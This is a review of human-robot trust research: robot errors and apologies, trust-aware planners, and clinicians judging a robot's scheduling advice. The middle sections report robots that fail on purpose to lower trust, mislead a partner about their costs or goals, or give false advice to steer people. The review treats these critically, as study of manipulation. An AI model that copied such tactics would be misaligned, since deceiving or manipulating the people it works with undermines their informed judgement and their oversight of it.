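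The errors reduced trust and influence in both groups. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that Pepper's influence score fell 60%, from 0.25 before the errors to 0.10 afterwards. In the Merced experiment, by contrast, most students still followed a robot towards danger after two admitted navigation errors. One likely reason for the difference is that Pepper's errors were in the advice itself, so the men could judge each suggestion as they heard it.

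The influence measure is also hard to interpret because Pepper's arguments were worse in the third interaction. A man who judged each argument on its merits would have changed his mind less often even if he trusted Pepper as much as before. To separate lost trust from the rejection of bad arguments, researchers would need to have Pepper make errors and then return to giving good advice. According to Humanoid Guide, trust predicted what the men did next only when Pepper was expressive. The still Pepper lost influence anyway, as one would expect if the men were just rejecting bad arguments.

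Accounts of the study differ on whether trust fell further with the expressive robot. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* says it fell faster and more dramatically, while Drexel University says it dropped sharply whether or not the robot was expressive. In their own article for general readers, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write that errors did damage whether or not Pepper was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled them. By their account, the evidence that expressiveness makes errors more damaging comes mainly from the brain and hormone results and their links with trust and behaviour.

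When the expressive Pepper made errors, activity rose in people's dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps to monitor uncertainty and broken expectations, and in their medial prefrontal cortex, which helps them work out what others intend. The two regions also began to work more closely together. The still Pepper's errors did not produce this pattern. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that people treat an expressive robot's mistake as a social offence and a still robot's mistake as a malfunction.

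The pattern fits that interpretation but doesn't establish it, because these regions are active in many kinds of thinking. Topoglu's doctoral dissertation, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (2026), includes both the Pepper study and an experiment in which people teamed up with a robot on mental tasks. In that experiment, the robot that worked properly raised prefrontal activity, along with trust and performance. Topoglu suggests that the activity reflects engagement during a joint task but error detection during a social conversation. This may be right, but then we would need to know the context to tell from the brain signal whether trust is rising or falling.

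Oxytocin rose during the errors with both versions of Pepper. Men with higher oxytocin trusted the expressive version less and took its advice less often. In exploratory analyses, closer coupling between the two brain regions predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence from the robot. The researchers suggest that oxytocin made the men more vigilant towards a partner that was breaking the rules.

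This fits poorly with the hormone's reputation and with an August 2026 paper by Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, summarised by the University of Zurich, which found that oxytocin makes men who are not very trusting by disposition more trusting. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the effect of oxytocin may depend on the situation. The Pepper researchers also only measured the hormone, so distrust or irritation may have raised oxytocin, rather than oxytocin causing them.

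Each group had about 25 men, so the contrast between the two Peppers is uncertain. In a group that small, a true correlation of 0.4 would fail to reach statistical significance about half the time. The lack of a clear link between oxytocin and trust in the still group is therefore weak evidence that no link exists.

The errors also always came last, after the men had spent well over an hour with Pepper, so tiredness or boredom could have affected every measure. Topoglu and colleagues checked for this with analyses in which the order varied and the measurements were further apart in time. The results were in the same direction, but the researchers describe the support as small. The sharp drop in reported trust is easier to believe than the chain from brain to hormone to behaviour, because the drop followed obvious errors and appeared in both groups.

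Older research found that people like and trust expressive robots despite their mistakes. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, cite a study in which people preferred an expressive robot that made errors to a more efficient one, and suggest that people forgive a robot's errors as long as it communicates. If so, the results may be compatible, since Pepper failed at communicating. A robot can still communicate well after dropping something, by looking sorry, but not if its mistake is to nod attentively and then interrupt.

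People were also reasonable to lose trust in Pepper after it gave bad advice. If an expressive manner makes people react more strongly to errors, it might help them match their trust to the robot's reliability. But they might also lose trust in a robot because it interrupts, even though it may still be good at its job.

### When no one is behind the curtain

With the hidden operator, the researchers could decide exactly when Pepper would go wrong, but they couldn't observe the usual failures of a talking robot, such as mishearing people and answering late. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, ran a small pilot without an operator. Each person worked alone in a room with Misty II, a small mobile robot, to find out who had stolen another robot and where it was. One version of Misty offered encouragement and help when its software inferred that the person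 was frustrated or stuck. A neutral version answered questions and checked in only briefly.

People who worked with the responsive version trusted it more afterwards, but the two groups did not reliably differ in how accurately they solved the puzzles. When spoken communication broke down, the responsive robot's advantage shrank. The pilot was exploratory, and because some people dropped out, the assignment to the two versions was not fully random.

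The two puzzles called for different amounts of trust. In the first, the person had to pick the thief from 24 suspects by asking yes-or-no questions, and Misty had the right answers. In the second, they had to find the missing robot from technical logs. Misty had no access to the logs and could give only general tips. A well-calibrated person would have relied on Misty much more in the first puzzle, but a single questionnaire at the end cannot show whether people did. Encouragement that raises trust equally in both puzzles would push people towards trusting Misty too much in the second.

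### Apologies and explanations

A robot that has lost someone's trust can try to win it back by apologising. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (December 2025) describes an experiment in which 30 university students did construction-style work with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen for a face. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it went to the storage area and reported how many bricks were left. The robot first succeeded and displayed a happy face. Then it failed, displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each step.

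| Point of measurement | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | Not measured separately |
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* reports that the apology restored 44% of the trust lost in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. These figures compare the same people before and after the apology, rather than a robot that apologised with one that said nothing, so some of the recovery may have happened anyway as the annoyance wore off. The students also answered the same questionnaire again just after watching the robot apologise, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

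On the individual questions, failure lowered ratings of the robot's competence most. When it failed to fetch bricks, its score for meeting the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41. After the apology in that task, ratings of its warmth rose to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence recovered only to the low 60s. That seems sensible, because the apology gave the students no new information about how well the robot worked. In the parcel depot, an apology for a missorted parcel would not change the error rate, so there would be just as much reason to check.

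Apologies did not work for everyone. Among the five students with the most favourable attitudes to robots, the apology made little difference in the fetching task, and among the five with the least favourable attitudes it lowered trust further. Students aged 25 to 30 kept their recovered trust through the pause, while those under 25 soon lost some of it. These groups of five to twelve people are too small to base a design on.

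After the first task, the researchers asked each student whether they would give the robot a similar job again, and only those who agreed went on to the second task. All 30 students have trust scores for both tasks, so apparently everyone was willing to continue after one failure and an apology. Each task contained one scripted failure, so the experiment could test people's tolerance for at most two. Students building a foam wall also had little to lose by giving the robot another chance, whereas a builder waiting for real materials might give up sooner.

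Unlike apologies, explanations can help people work out what the robot's behaviour means. Kox and colleagues studied this with 82 people on a virtual military mission. Participants learned in training how the robot would normally reach its goal, but during the mission it left the planned route. It gave some participants regular updates explaining what it was doing and why, and gave others no such updates. The detour turned out better than the original plan for half of the participants and worse for the rest.

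Trust fell when the robot left the route without an explanation, but held steady when it gave one. People did not find the mission more demanding when the robot explained itself. The outcome also affected trust, by about the same amount whether or not the robot had given an explanation.

Leaving the route was not necessarily an error. A robot that has a goal instead of a fixed set of instructions may find a better way to reach it, and a person who doesn't know the reason for the detour may take over needlessly. Explaining the reason prevents this undertrust. It is harder to say whether people should trust the robot just as much when the detour goes badly. If the robot made a reasonable choice with the information it had, one bad result is little reason to trust it less. If its reasoning was poor, a persuasive explanation could do harm.

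An explanation is most useful when it helps a person predict the robot's next error, for example if the parcel-sorting robot reported that it had misread a handwritten label. The explanations in the TNO study gave the reasons for one detour, which helps somewhat in judging the next, but the published results cover how much people trusted the robot, not how well they could tell good detours from bad ones.

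In the construction study, apologising restored warmth more than competence, so it might work better for conversational offences like Pepper's than for failed deliveries. Ayaz and colleagues want to test whether acknowledging an error, apologising or signalling good intentions can repair trust in an expressive robot.

The tests of these repairs were also short, so the effects had little time to wear off. In the construction study, sessions lasted at most two hours and the last measurement came after a short pause, while the TNO study covered a single mission. Topoglu's dissertation describes a longer experiment, in which people worked with a robot on four consecutive days and some switched from a faulty version to a sound one. Those who had started with the faulty version reported more rapport with the sound one. The sound robot had not apologised or explained anything, so good work after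 bad may be an effective repair on its own, although the robot probably seemed better by comparison with a worse one.

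## Robots that plan around their partner's trust

A robot can estimate how much its partner trusts it as they work together and use that estimate to choose what to do next. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues programmed a robot arm to do this while it cleared a table with a person. Their *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018, journal version 2020) extended the work to robots that sometimes fail.

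Three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass are on the table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either relies on it by doing nothing or steps in and moves the object themselves. The team scores points for each object.

| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot clears it | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

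The team loses no points if the robot drops a bottle, so the person has no reason to stop it from taking one. Letting it take the glass gains points on average only if its success rate $s$ is above 0.75, where $3s - 9(1-s)$ becomes positive. The robot could handle every object, but people who were new to it often stopped it from moving the glass. Each time, the team missed out on three points because of their undertrust.

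### Planning when something is hidden

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a series of choices. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the present state came about. To solve the process is to find a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, with the highest expected total reward:

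$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 (0.99 for the table-clearing robot) that makes later rewards count slightly less.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden. A doctor choosing treatments faces this problem because she sees symptoms and test results but not the disease. A POMDP planner keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state, and revises it after every observation. Its policy gives an action for each belief. The planner may choose an action partly to gain information, as a doctor orders a test before operating.

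For the table-clearing robot, the visible part of the state is which of the five objects are still on the table (32 combinations). The hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot's only evidence of that trust is whether the person steps in.

### How the model links trust to behaviour

The planner needs to know how likely a person is to step in at each level of trust. Chen and colleagues assume that trust $\theta$ determines the person's estimate $b$ of the chance that the robot will succeed with object $j$, and that this estimate determines what the person does:

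$$b = S(\gamma_j\theta + \eta_j), \qquad P(\text{person lets it act}) = S\big(b\,r_j^S + (1-b)\,r_j^F\big)$$

The function $S(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, $r_j^S$ and $r_j^F$ are the points for success and failure, and $\gamma_j$ and $\eta_j$ are constants estimated from data for each object. Someone who thinks the robot has a 90% chance of succeeding with the glass expects 1.8 points from letting it try, and lets it try about 86% of the time. At 75%, the person expects zero points and lets it try half the time. At 50%, the person lets it try only 5% of the time.

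The formula works better for the glass than for the bottles. The expected value of letting the robot take a bottle always lies between 0 and 1, so the formula gives a 27% to 50% chance that the person will step in, however much they trust the robot. It therefore cannot represent someone who never steps in when the robot takes a bottle.

A second part of the model describes how trust changes after each outcome $e$, such as "cleared the can" or "person took the glass":

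$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \alpha_e\theta + \beta_e + \text{noise}$$

Chen and colleagues estimated these constants using data from 222 people recruited online, who watched videos of the robot reaching for objects, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, with the largest drops among people who had trusted it most. When people stepped in, their trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

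Undertrust can therefore persist. A depot worker who checks a parcel's label finds out whether the robot was right, but someone who takes the wine glass away never learns whether the robot could have handled it. To gain trust, the robot needs to succeed at tasks the person will let it do.

Chen and colleagues also fitted a rival model without trust, in which each person's estimate of the robot stays fixed. The model with trust fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4 (higher is better). But it also has at least three more parameters, and under Akaike's criterion, a common rule for comparing models, each extra parameter should improve the log-likelihood by at least one unit. By this rule the two models are about equal, so the case for including trust depends more on how well the robot performs when it uses the trust model.

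### A worked example

Suppose the table holds one bottle and one glass, and the robot never drops anything. Trust is either high or low, and each is equally likely at the start. If the robot clears an object, the probability of high trust rises to 0.7, and otherwise it stays the same. People with high trust step in 10% of the time for the bottle and 20% for the glass, compared with 30% and 80% for people with low trust.

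If the robot starts with the bottle, it clears it with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.8$. After that success, the chance of being allowed to take the glass is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. If the person took the bottle, the chance is still 0.5. The expected total is

$$0.8 \times 1 + (0.8 \times 0.62 + 0.2 \times 0.5) \times 3 \approx 2.59$$

If it starts with the glass, it clears it half the time. The chance of clearing the bottle is then 0.84 after a success and 0.8 after an intervention, so the expected total is

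$$0.5 \times 3 + (0.5 \times 0.84 + 0.5 \times 0.8) \times 1 = 2.32$$

| Order | Chance of clearing the bottle | Chance of clearing the glass | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle first | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.59 |
| Glass first | 0.82 | 0.50 | 2.32 |

If trust never changed, both orders would yield 2.30. Starting with the bottle is better because extra trust matters far more for the glass, where a partner with low trust usually intervenes.

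The example leaves out the robot's ability to learn from what the person does. Someone who lets the robot take the glass probably trusts it, so the probability of high trust should rise from 0.5 to 0.8 on that evidence alone. If the person intervenes instead, it should fall to 0.2. Letting the robot take the bottle is much weaker evidence and raises the probability only to 0.56. If we include this inference and assume that 40% of people with low trust move to high trust after a success, the totals become 2.55 and 2.31, so the bottle should still go first.

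The example also has two levels of trust instead of seven, and two objects instead of five. It assumes that clearing a bottle builds as much trust as clearing a glass, although a person learns more from seeing the robot handle a glass. Most importantly, it assumes that the robot never fails. If the robot is likely to break the glass, the best order can change completely.

### The table-clearing experiments

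Chen and colleagues compared two versions of the robot. The trust-aware version moved the three bottles first and left the glass until last. The other ignored changes in trust and took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. Neither dropped anything. Participants filled in questionnaires for the researchers, but the trust-aware robot estimated trust only from its model and what people did.

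| | Online, with videos | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trust-aware robot | 101 | 10 |
| People with the other robot | 100 | 10 |
| Fewer interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Fewer interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |
| Approximate effect on points (Cohen's d) | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The trust-aware robot scored significantly more points in both experiments. The effect sizes were converted from the published test statistics. The one for the physical robot is very imprecise because only 20 people took part, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.5. It is still encouraging that a model learned from people watching videos was useful with a robot in the same room.

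Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to a primacy effect, in which early successes affect trust more than later ones. People who let the robot take the glass at the start were especially impressed, and this offset the more frequent interventions. Planning seems to have helped because people trusted the robot at the right moment, rather than because they trusted it more overall.

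A much simpler robot might have done as well by starting with the objects that would matter least if dropped. This rule gives practically the same order without any estimate of trust, but the experiments did not include a robot that followed it. They show that order matters, but not how much the robot gained by estimating each person's trust. That estimate should matter more when people differ widely and the robot has to treat them differently.

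### Why more trust is not the goal

A robot that tried to maximise trust would treat every human intervention as a problem, but some interventions prevent accidents. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that breaks the glass in 90% of its attempts. Letting it try loses the team an average of 7.8 points ($0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times 9 = -7.8$), so the person should step in, but high trust makes them less likely to do so.

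The planner had the robot go for the glass first, while trust was still low. The researchers then allowed the simulated robot to fail on purpose and cut the value of a bottle to 0.3 points. The robot now began with the can to test the simulated person's trust. If the person stepped in, trust was probably low already, and the robot went for the glass. If the person let it take the can, the robot deliberately dropped the bottles to reduce trust before reaching for the glass.

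Dropping three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass. At the original value of one point per bottle, the increase would have to be about 38 percentage points.

Over 10,000 simulated runs each, this planner averaged −1.36 points and one that maximised trust averaged −1.65. The difference is statistically significant but tiny compared with the variation between runs (a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.06). Even without this difference, there would still be a case against maximising trust, because someone who trusts a robot that breaks nine glasses in ten trusts it far too much, and a robot that encourages this trust is working against the team.

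In simulation, maximising trust did slightly worse than the task-focused planner, even when the robot never failed. Maximising trust can lead a robot to spend time winning trust it doesn't need, whereas the task-focused planner builds trust only if that is likely to earn more points later.

### Does such a robot manipulate its partner?

People may object that a robot is manipulating them if it chooses its actions to influence their attitude. One reasonable test is whether the robot's behaviour misleads them about what it can do or what it is trying to achieve.

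Moving the bottles first passes this test fairly well. The successes are real, and a new employee might also start with easy jobs. But success with a sealed plastic bottle is weak evidence that the robot can handle a wine glass. If the robot were bad at handling glass, the same order could lead people to trust it too much. The penalty for breakages protects against this only if the designers have given the planner an accurate failure rate.

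A robot that drops bottles on purpose may protect the glass, but it leaves the person believing that it is bad at something it does well. Ideally, the person would trust the robot with bottles and not with glasses. A model with a single trust score can't represent that difference, so the planner lowers trust in everything. Chen and colleagues also assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who discovered that the robot was failing on purpose might stop responding as the model predicts.

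The objection is stronger when the robot and the person want different things. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) give the example of a person and a robot setting a table. Both want plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. If the person knows that carrying takes the robot little effort, the robot brings all four plates and the person brings none. If the person doesn't know this and takes the robot's actions at face value, the robot does best by bringing only one plate, because the person then concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two more.

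| | Robot's plates | Person's plates | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's costs | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Person takes its actions at face value | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The robot gains 0.4 and the person loses 2.0. The robot chooses the misleading action because it has the highest reward, not because anyone programmed it to deceive. A more suspicious person can be safe, but only if they already have good reason to think carrying is easy for the robot.

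Losey and Sadigh also tested the idea on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to help a simulated robot balance a pole on a cart. One version of the robot always helped, while the other was designed to make people participate more by first pushing the pole off balance. With the second robot, people did more of the work, and the pole stayed up for less of the time. They felt they understood both robots about equally well, but wrongly thought that the second robot's goal was not to keep the pole upright. The study is small, but it shows that people can be misled about a robot's goal without feeling confused.

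Losey and Sadigh point out that misleading people can benefit them. For example, a patient relearning to use an arm may recover better if a robot helps less than it could. But a therapist can tell the patient about this plan and ask for consent, and a robot's designers could do the same.

A robot can have a reason to manipulate its partner's trust even when the two share a goal. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts buildings for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. They compared two assumptions about what people do when they distrust the robot, which were that they ignore it and use their own judgement, or that they do the opposite of what it recommends.

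Under the second assumption, a robot that optimizes only for the mission can benefit from giving false advice. Suppose the person follows the robot's advice 20% of the time and does the opposite 80% of the time. If there is a threat inside, honest advice gets them into protective gear with probability 0.2, and false advice with probability 0.8. The robot also gains little by winning back their trust, because it can steer them just as well without it. *ToP-ToM* (2023) reports that a robot policy trained without regard to trust used the same strategy in a simulated game of bluffing.

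Guo and colleagues' remedy is to give the robot a bonus for actions that increase trust. The bonus shrinks as the mission goes on, so the robot builds trust early and then concentrates on the task. In their simulations, this discouraged false advice with little loss of performance. However, it addresses only one kind of manipulation, and it is unclear how often people do the opposite of what a robot tells them. A simpler safeguard would be to forbid the robot from giving advice that its own estimates contradict, or from failing on purpose, even when the planner predicts that doing so would raise the score.

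### Asking for help

The table-clearing arm could not speak, which is partly why dropping bottles looked like a useful way to warn people. A robot that can communicate can ask the person to take over, which is more honest. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) worked out when it should ask.

In one simulation, a mobile robot collected items from grocery shelves while a person watched through its cameras. The robot could try to pick up an item or ask the person to do it with a joystick, and the person could interrupt the robot's attempt. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when the way to the item was clear and 75% when there were obstacles. The team gained 3 points for a success, lost 4 for a failure, gained 1 if the robot asked for help, and gained none if the person interrupted.

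Mangalindan and colleagues first had 33 people do 71 trials each. The researchers used the participants' behaviour to estimate how trust, which could be high or low, changed after each event.

| Event | Low trust becomes high | High trust becomes low |
|---|---|---|
| Success, easy item | 0% | 0% |
| Success, hard item | 64% | 0% |
| Failure, easy item | 0% | 71% |
| Failure, hard item | 12% | 33% |
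| Asking for help, hard item | 13% | 0% |

People apparently forgave failure more readily when the task was hard, as people with well-calibrated trust should. But easy successes did nothing to restore lost trust, which seems to conflict with the table-clearing robot's strategy of starting with bottles. Perhaps easy successes reassure people who have just met a robot but not those who have already seen it fail.

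Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help can build trust because it makes the robot seem careful. The evidence is thin, since the 13% figure has a margin of error of about 17 points.

Under the resulting policy, the robot never asks for help with easy items, and it asks for help with hard ones unless the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. A calculation that ignores future trust gives almost the same threshold. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard item is worth 1.25 points on average. People allow the attempt 94% of the time when trust is high and 43% when it is low, so trying is worth 1.18 or 0.54 points respectively, compared with 1 for asking. The two options are worth the same when the probability of high trust is 0.73. In this task, the robot needs an estimate of the person's current trust, but planning for their future trust seems to add very little.

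In a second experiment, 18 people each worked with this trust-aware robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other. People also rated the trust-aware robot more trustworthy, at 50.7 compared with 44.9.

The comparison robot was a weak baseline. It never asked for help because the researchers had calculated that trying a hard item was worth 1.02 points on average, barely more than the 1 point for asking. A robot that always asked for help with hard items would have been a better test. By the model's figures, it would average about 76 points over the 40 trials. A robot that people never interrupted would average about 81, so the median of 84 probably reflects some luck, or people stepping in at the right moments.

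Other researchers have used the same kind of model for different decisions. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) uses one to study how a medicine-delivery robot should respond after a failure. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses one to choose a robot's route when the person may take over.

### Trust in what the robot is trying to do

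All of these planners treat trust as a single quantity that depends mainly on whether the robot succeeds. But a passenger might think a self-driving car can handle traffic and still worry that it will take risks to arrive sooner. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, presented at a 2019 conference) describes an experiment that separated these two judgements.

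Researchers recruited 400 people for an online game in which software chose where a drone went. They told half the players that a robot was making the choices and the other half that another person was. The drone was either good or bad at flying in poor weather, and either cautious or inclined to take risks for a bigger reward. The study uses "intention" to mean this attitude to risk, not goodwill or malice.

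Players first saw how the drone did in five searches. Before each search, they could let the drone choose the location or give up points to take control. They then decided whether to let it make maps and fight fires, but did not see the results of those tasks.

People in the robot group noticed both the drone's ability and its risk-taking. Between 53% and 70% of them, depending on the type of drone, correctly identified which of the four types they had worked with, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Their judgements of the two qualities also carried over to new tasks somewhat separately. Ability ratings changed less when the new task was mapping, which needed the same flying skills, and risk-taking ratings changed less when it was firefighting, which involved similar gambles. These differences were small, at 3 and 6 points on a 100-point scale.

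A combination of trust, judged ability and judged intention was a better predictor of whether people would hand over control than overall trust was. The effect of intention depended on whether it matched the player's own. Players who liked risk were more willing to hand over control to a drone they thought took risks, and cautious players were less willing. People who thought they were working with another person reported more trust but did not hand over control significantly more often.

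A low trust score is ambiguous for a trust-aware robot. If a person steps in because they doubt the robot's skill, succeeding at an easy task may help. If they step in because the robot takes risks they wouldn't take, more successes may change nothing, and the robot should take fewer risks or explain its priorities. Xie and colleagues tested this only in a survey, with no real drone and nothing at stake beyond a possible $10 bonus, but Lee and See's distinction between trust in performance and trust in purpose is consistent with it.

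### Aiming for enough trust

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose that robots aim for "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task at hand rather than as high as possible. They have in mind teams such as firefighters searching a building with several robots they may never have worked with before.

How much trust is enough depends on what is at stake, as with the ordinary parcels and urgent medicines in the depot. Webb and Hunt describe three responses when trust and the task don't match. The robot can build or repair trust. It can dampen trust, for example by warning people that the next task may be too hard for it. Or the team can reduce the trust the task requires by giving people more control. A rover that maps an empty building by itself might hand its controls to a person when it finds someone injured.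 This third response is the most useful addition to the earlier planners because it doesn't require changing how much anyone trusts the robot. It is also hard to call manipulation, because the team agrees before the mission on when control should pass to a person.

The idea of "good enough" carries a risk, however, because people can trust a robot enough to cooperate with it even when it isn't good enough for the job. Webb and Hunt allow for this by including dampening, but dampening works only if the robot or its operators know when its abilities fall short.

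The proposal also depends on measuring trust during a mission, when nobody has time for questionnaires. Webb and Hunt suggest combining clues such as how often people override the robot, how close they stand to it and how they move. They cite their group's experiment in which 22 people searched about 200 square metres with two rovers. The more closely a person's movements were synchronised with those of the rover they used most, the better their trust held up. After the researchers cut communications during the search, one participant said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." The link between movement and trust is a correlation in a small group, and the full system for measuring and managing trust is still an outline.

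### How far this has left the laboratory

None of these experiments took place in a workplace, a home or a real emergency. Chen and colleagues tested a physical robot with 20 people from their own university, Webb and Hunt ran their rovers in a test area, and most of the other evidence comes from simulations and online games. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) describes a model that uses people's body language to predict how close they would like a robot to come and how fast they would like it to move, but the researchers have not yet tested it in a robot that adjusts as it works. Heron and Lau note that researchers rarely study trust in fully autonomous robots.

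Planning around trust would be difficult in everyday use. Chen and colleagues needed data from 222 people to model trust in a robot that moves five objects, and a kitchen or warehouse has thousands. They also set the value of each object by hand and assumed that the robot's abilities never change. In practice, a robot's abilities change as its software is updated and its grippers wear, and its users may disagree about what a broken glass is worth. People also step in for reasons unrelated to trust, for instance because they are in a hurry or want a drink from the bottle. A planner that treats every intervention as a sign of distrust would then make the robot try to gain the trust of someone who already trusts it.

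## Nurses and doctors taking scheduling advice from a robot

Most people in the experiments described so far were students or online volunteers with no training in the task. Nurses and doctors can compare advice about running their own ward with what they would have done anyway. Gombolay, Yang and colleagues studied how 17 clinicians responded to good and bad advice from a robot in *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care* (2016). They later expanded the study to 24 clinicians and published the fuller results as *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (2018).

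### The resource nurse's job

The resource nurse on a labour ward assigns each patient a nurse and a bed or operating room. She also assigns technicians to operations and calls in extra staff. If the ward gets too busy, she can delay planned caesareans or care for patients herself. The resource nurse at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston coordinates 10 nurses, 20 patients and 20 rooms at once, according to *MIT robot helps nurses schedule tasks on labor floor* (Conner-Simons, 2016).

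The nurse who assigns the other nurses to patients doesn't know when the next patient will arrive, how long each labour will last or who will need surgery. A labour nurse can usually care for two patients, but only one if that patient is pushing or in the operating room. An assignment that looks sensible at noon may leave nobody free at two o'clock.

Hospital robots that carry supplies add to this work, because someone has to tell them what to do. Gombolay and colleagues wanted a robot that could help with the planning. A computer can't just search for the best schedule, since there are more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possibilities. No one had written down exactly what a good resource nurse is trying to achieve, either. Experts can list what they consider, such as how busy each nurse is, but they find it hard to explain how they weigh these factors.

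### Learning from the options nurses passed over

The program therefore learned from nurses' choices. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. Seven resource nurses played a computer simulation of the ward for two and a half hours, covering 60 hours of simulated time and making more than 3,000 decisions. For each decision, the program compared the option the nurse chose with every option the nurse did not choose.

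Suppose the resource nurse can assign a new patient to nurse A, who has no patients, nurse B, who has one, or nurse C, who has two, and she chooses A. The program subtracts B's workload from A's to get −1 and C's from A's to get −2, and labels both differences "preferred". It labels the reverse differences, +1 and +2, "not preferred". It does not compare B with C, because the choice of A doesn't show which of them the resource nurse would have picked next. The real comparisons cover several features at once, including the type of patient, the type of bed and whether the bed is occupied.

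From these examples the program builds a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the features that ends in a prediction. Given any two options $i$ and $j$, the tree predicts whether an expert would prefer $i$, in which case $f(i,j)=1$, or not, in which case $f(i,j)=0$. The program then recommends the option that wins the most comparisons:

$$\text{recommendation} = \arg\max_i \sum_{j \neq i} f(i,j)$$

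If the tree has learned that experts prefer less busy nurses, A wins two comparisons, B wins one and C wins none.

The method needs little data, because each decision yields two training examples for every option not chosen. It also works with inconsistent teachers. On artificial scheduling problems, it averaged at least 90% accuracy after training on 15 schedules from a simulated expert who chose wrongly 20% of the time.

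### Good advice and deliberately bad advice

None of the 24 nurses and doctors in the experiment had helped to train the program. Each played the resource nurse in four ten-minute games, each simulating about four hours on the ward. The system recommended a room or a nurse for a patient about nine times per game, and the player accepted or rejected each recommendation.

A Nao, a small humanoid robot that gestured as it spoke, gave the advice in two of the games, and the computer alone gave it in the other two. Both used the same synthetic voice and showed the same kind of text on the screen, so the comparison isolates the effect of the robot's body and gestures fairly well.

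The advice was good in two consecutive games and bad in the other two. About half the players had the good advice first, and the researchers told none of the players that its quality would vary. Good advice was the program's top-ranked option, and bad advice was its bottom-ranked one, which was often impossible, such as moving a patient into an occupied room. To avoid making the test too easy, the researchers randomly mixed in the worst options that were still possible, such as giving a new patient to a nurse who was already busy.

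### Counting the two kinds of error

A player can accept bad advice, which is misuse, or reject good advice, which is disuse. Misuse needs to be calculated as a share of the bad advice and disuse as a share of the good advice, because a player who accepted everything would never reject good advice but would accept all the bad advice.

| Source and quality of advice | Accepted | Rejected | Error rate |
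|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, good | 188 | 20 | 9.6% |
| Robot, bad | 26 | 178 | 12.7% |
| Screen, good | 176 | 27 | 13.3% |
| Screen, bad | 21 | 193 | 9.8% |

The clinicians accepted about 90% of the robot's good advice and rejected 87% of its bad advice. Counting both kinds of error, they were wrong 11.2% of the time with the robot and 11.5% with the screen.

These figures are less impressive if much of the bad advice was obviously impossible to follow. If half of it was, and the clinicians rejected all of that half, they accepted about 22% of the bad advice that they could have followed.

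Advice was also labelled "good" only because the program predicted that an expert would make the same choice. Obstetricians and labour-ward staff reviewed what the program had learned, but the experiment did not measure whether simulated patients fared better. Some rejections of "good" advice were probably correct. In a related test without a robot, Gombolay and colleagues found similar rates: 15 labour nurses accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones. They rejected some of the "good" recommendations because one room on the ward had cardiac monitoring equipment. The researchers hadn't known this, so the program couldn't take it into account when placing patients with heart problems.

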